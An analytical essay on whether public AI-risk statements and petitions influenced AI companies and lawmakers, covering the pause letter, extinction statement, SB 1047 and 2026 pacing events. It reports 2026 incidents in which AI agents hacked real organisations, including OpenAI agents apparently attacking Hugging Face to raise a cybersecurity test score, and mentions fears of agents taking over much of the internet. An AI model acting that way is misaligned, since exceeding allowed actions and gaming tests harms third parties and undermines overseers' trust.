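A first act of support may also satisfy people's wish to look good, leaving them less reason to do more. In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kristofferson, White and Peloza offered Canadian students a free poppy, which commemorates soldiers killed in war. Some students wore the poppy where others could see it, and some received it in an envelope. When the researchers then asked for donations to veterans, students with a hidden poppy gave 86 cents on average and those with a visible one gave 34 cents. Students who had received no poppy gave 15 cents, which was not reliably less than the visible group. Wearing a poppy in public therefore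 did not clearly reduce giving, but it encouraged giving much less than accepting one in private did.

The researchers found the same pattern with other kinds of token support. The difference between public and private supporters narrowed when people felt closely connected to the cause or thought about the values they shared with it.

A famous person who signs an AI statement is much like a student who wore the poppy visibly. Most signatories of the superintelligence statement are more like the students who were given a poppy in an envelope, since hardly anyone they know will find their names. They may therefore be more likely than the celebrities to write to a legislator when the organisers later ask. Researchers who have spent years worrying about AI are a partial exception, because they already feel connected to the cause.

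These experiments are a poor guide to how chief executives will act after signing a statement. The larger requests were for an afternoon of someone's time, space on their lawn or a small amount of money, while stopping a training run could make a company lose its lead over its competitors. Executives also choose whether to sign, while the researchers assigned the first request at random.

Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 and the pacing statement in July 2026, and by the end of November he had promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic and delayed its next model. This sequence is consistent with a small request leading to larger ones. Long-standing concern could also explain both the signatures and the decisions, since Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016.

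### What impresses politicians

The sociologist Charles Tilly thought that protesters gain influence by showing that they are respectable, united, numerous and committed. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested this idea by showing Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports about a demonstration, altered so that the protesters displayed more or less of each quality. The politicians then said how important the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do.

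The size of the protest and the unity of the protesters influenced legislators' answers most. Commitment mattered less, although it is the quality closest to signing at personal risk, which is what makes a demanding statement informative. If legislators react to open letters in the same way, an organiser would gain more from a long list of signers and a consistent message than from signers who had taken such a risk.

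The pause letter had far more signatures than the extinction statement, but some of its signers told interviewers that they disagreed with its main demand. Signers of the extinction statement agreed more about its one sentence, but a politician who asked them what to do next would have found much less unity.

The experiment measured what politicians said they would do just after watching a short report. Their existing views also had a strong effect on their answers. A legislator who hears from companies, party leaders and voters for months may forget a list of names before voting.

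### After the pause letter

No laboratory is known to have paused because of the pause letter. In April 2023, about two weeks after the letter's release, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was correcting an early version of the letter, which had said OpenAI was already training it, and was describing the company's existing plans rather than complying with the letter.

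The letter's organisers claim more influence on governments. Six months after it was published, the Future of Life Institute said that the letter had started "the global conversation about AI risk". The institute listed a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House among the events that had followed. Stuart Russell, who had advised on the letter, wrote that humanity had ignored earlier warnings and that governments began to pay attention after the letter.

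Gary Marcus, another prominent signer, was less satisfied, complaining on the same page of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities" and noting that no new laws had passed. By the first anniversary, Aguirre could add President Biden's executive order on AI, the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act, and the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries agreed to cooperate on safety. He did not claim the letter had caused any of them.

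The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the letter. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had also given legislators a reason to pay attention to AI. Biden's order required companies to report on very large training runs, which resembles the letter's call for oversight of computing power, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The best evidence that the pause letter influenced politicians is a reply from a group of members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act. In their own open letter in April 2023, they cited the pause letter, rejected some of its more alarmist claims and agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. Instead of the pause that the signers had demanded, they asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a global summit.

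### After the extinction statement

Two leaders of government institutions quoted the extinction statement in full. One of them, von der Leyen, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. She called for international cooperation on AI's risks, including a panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. In the same speech she offered to let European start-ups train AI models on the EU's supercomputers. She evidently saw no conflict between making the risk a priority and helping companies build more AI.

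Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the sentence the following month and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate and that people did not need to lose sleep over the danger. A government that responded this way to a demand for a pause could hardly have claimed to accept it.

Sunak was already interested in the subject before the statement appeared. Six days earlier he had met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". All three signed the statement he later quoted, so their private conversation with him may have mattered more than their signatures. But the one-sentence statement gave Sunak a short, respectable summary of the danger to use in a speech. The Center for AI Safety had wanted to make the subject easier to discuss, and here it seems to have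 succeeded.

#### The signers and California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 gave some signers a chance to support a law. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, which in its final form covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a violation led to serious harm. Nate Soares thought the bill too mild for the danger, but it was a much larger ask of the companies than the extinction statement.

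| Person or company | Earlier statement | Position on SB 1047 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction statement | Supported |
| Yoshua Bengio | Pause letter and extinction statement | Supported |
| Stuart Russell | Pause letter and extinction statement | Supported |
| Elon Musk | Pause letter | Supported |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the extinction statement | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable |
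| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement | Opposed |
| Google | Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, signed the extinction statement | Opposed |
| Meta | Leaders had not signed the extinction statement at launch | Opposed |

OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the risks of the most powerful models and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Someone who took the risk of extinction seriously could have opposed the bill for these reasons. But two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing an actual proposal.

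In July, Anthropic asked legislators to amend the bill, and they adopted several of its amendments. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain. Anthropic therefore did more than OpenAI to help the bill pass, though it also weakened the bill.

More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, urged Newsom to sign the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people used them.

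Altman's signature on the extinction statement was a poor guide to what OpenAI would do. OpenAI and Google took the same side on SB 1047 as Meta, whose leaders had not signed. The famous scientists who signed were more consistent. They had no company to protect, and many had been asking for regulation before the statement or the bill existed. A fair test would also include the many signers who took no public position on the bill.

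In 2025 California passed SB 53, a milder law than SB 1047, with Anthropic's support. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its passage gives some support to Soares's friend, who had thought a milder version of SB 1047 might survive, although another year of AI progress may also have influenced legislators.

Company leaders can give grave warnings without promising anything. According to Common Dreams, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned after the November 2026 elections that people could lose control of superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with much of the warning but pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it slow down.

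### After the pacing statement

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the pacing statement within a day of its publication on 28 July 2026. Both companies were already moving in that direction, so the endorsements are weak evidence that employees persuaded their employers.

On 4 June Anthropic had said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It had promised to help build the systems for doing so. OpenAI argued in a report the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules. A statement asking the US government to develop tools was compatible with both positions.

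According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development. OpenAI's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the petition changed the company's position. Employees may still have influenced the company while the organisers were drafting the petition, but Altman's remark doesn't show who persuaded whom.

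The pacing statement gained some political support. On 4 August, Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, backed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*. But he began with the "serious warnings from the people building" AI and the recent cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had hacked real organisations. He concluded that the United States needed "clear, mandatory rules", which the statement did not request.

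The most important of those cases was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, a week before the pacing statement. OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The pause therefore had a cause independent of the pacing statement.

Other companies soon reported similar problems. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, Meta's Muse attacked another company, and Google reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies the previous May. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two of the incidents disclosed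 in July.

| Decision | When the company made it public | Reason it or its leader gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses model training | July 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks | Late August 2026 | Concern about recent incidents |
| Anthropic promises access for outside evaluators | September 2026 | Faster AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face |
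| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 2026 | Safety and security work |
| Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | 30 November 2026 | A higher standard of safety |

None of these explanations mentions the pacing statement. That doesn't prove the signatures had no effect, because companies might prefer not to admit that their staff had pressured them. But when a company pauses some of its training after its own models have hacked other organisations, the incidents are a simpler explanation for the pause than the signatures.

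#### Amodei's change of mind

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He was convinced by how much faster AI was advancing now that it was helping to build its successors, and by the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown how a group of AI agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet.

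The essay has nearly the same title as the pacing statement, and Amodei linked to the statement when he introduced his plan. He had signed it in July, so it probably helped him name the policy and gave him reason to expect support. But he attributes his change of mind to events that would have happened without the statement.

He also wrote that slowing AI had made "little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He supported a slowdown three years later for reasons that he thought had not existed then, so his support hardly shows that he had come round to the argument of the pause letter's organisers.

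#### A voluntary accord

The US government was slow to respond. In mid-September, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the industry's warnings were meeting "political intransigence in Washington". Two weeks later, Trump signed an accord on AI with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The accord is voluntary. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, it left room for future regulation but dealt mainly with measures such as internal and external safety audits. Such measures could help a government find out whether companies were slowing down, but audits of American companies are a small part of the "international effort" that the pacing statement called for.

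The companies' support for the pacing statement doesn't explain who joined the accord. Musk joined, although his company was the most noticeable absence from the pacing statement. Zuckerberg also joined, though few of Meta's employees had signed the statement at its launch. The president's invitation may have been enough to persuade them to join.

Another White House measure, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, comes closer to the request. In the November essay, Amodei praised the government for setting it up and for encouraging further cooperation. The two countries could build on this if they ever needed to slow AI together. Like the accord, however, the hotline came after a summer of AI models hacking companies, and those attacks could explain it at least as well as a petition could.

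### The announcements of 30 November

Amodei's November essay asks for considerably more than the pacing statement. It proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators who work inside AI companies. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the proposals would also let the US government halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

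He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. Under his proposal, the government would halt a particular model only if it failed to meet a safety requirement. The pause letter had asked every laboratory to stop immediately, whatever its safety measures.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by moving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He promised a longer delay if progress was unsatisfactory.

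Anthropic delayed one stage of one model by at least six weeks. This is closer to what the signers of the pause letter wanted than anything a laboratory did in 2023, but it falls well short of the pause of at least six months that they wanted from all the leading companies. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow.

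#### Why Anthropic delayed its model

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused this delay. The attack on Hugging Face may still have contributed indirectly, because in September he had named it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Anthropic may have raised its standards because of what happened in July, rather than in response to a new incident in November.

Politics may have mattered as well. The Business Times reported that public concern and Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. A company that expects new rules has good reason to propose its own and show that it can follow them. Anthropic had also begun selling shares to the public on 19 November, which gave it many new investors to reassure.

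The MisAnthropic statement, which accused Anthropic of not being safe, appeared twelve days before the essay. It is unclear whether the criticism influenced Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, which had been due to start in November. Amodei wrote only that the company had made the decision "recently", so nobody outside the company can tell whether it came before the statement.

It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Investors may not have minded the delay, or they may have been reacting to other news, since the shares had fallen the week before.

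#### OpenAI's proposal and the response in Congress

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

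Altman is not confirmed as a signer of the superintelligence statement, but this proposal, like the statement, would make further progress depend on safety. The statement also requires public support. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should go, but did not say how it would decide. Their practical reason for wanting shared standards was that OpenAI's pause in September had come at "a real competitive cost".

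In September, Anthropic and OpenAI went further than signing a statement and committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praised the companies for letting evaluators in but wrote that they were not providing all the access they had promised, partly because they had intellectual property to protect.

By early December, members of Congress had drafted several bills but had not agreed on what a law should contain. Leading proposals would require incident reports and continuous independent evaluation of the most powerful models. Some legislators wanted companies to keep a "kill switch" that could stop their systems.

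The bill closest to one of the large asks came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September. According to Common Dreams, it would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place and create a new Cabinet-level agency. The bill combines the demands of the superintelligence statement and the pause letter. But WPXI describes its ban as permanent, while the ban proposed in the superintelligence statement could be lifted if two conditions are met. Sanders may have taken the general idea from the statement, from scientists such as Hinton, whom he often cites, or from both.

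Campaigners have not settled on a smaller ask since then. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt development of all the most powerful AI systems. The campaign is modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, wants the pause to give Congress time to write good laws.

### How to tell whether a statement changed a decision

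The most direct evidence that signatures led to action would be a company's plans from just before and just after a statement. Suppose an internal schedule from 27 July 2026 showed that Anthropic planned to start a training run in August, and minutes from the next week recorded that managers had postponed it because hundreds of their staff had signed the pacing statement. That would be much stronger evidence than a pause in August by itself. Evaluators with full access to Anthropic could look for such records, though the company might not let them publish what they found.

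Earlier drafts of a law would help show whether a statement influenced it. If legislators added a requirement after the statement appeared, used its wording and had not considered the idea before, the statement probably contributed. A quotation in a speech is weaker evidence, because the politician may have decided on the policy first and looked for a quotation afterwards.

Comparing companies could help to separate the effect of the signatures from the effect of the incidents. Google and Meta also had models that hacked other organisations, but a much smaller share of staff signed the pacing statement at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic. If, among companies with similar incidents, those where a larger share of staff signed slowed down more, the signatures might have made a difference. But Anthropic's managers may already have been more cautious, for the same reasons that so many of its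 employees signed.

An experiment could avoid this problem. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole studied a campaign for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. They randomly chose which state legislators would receive calls from constituents and found that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Before a vote, the organisers of an AI statement could send a random half of the legislators a list of signers from their own districts, then compare how the two halves voted.
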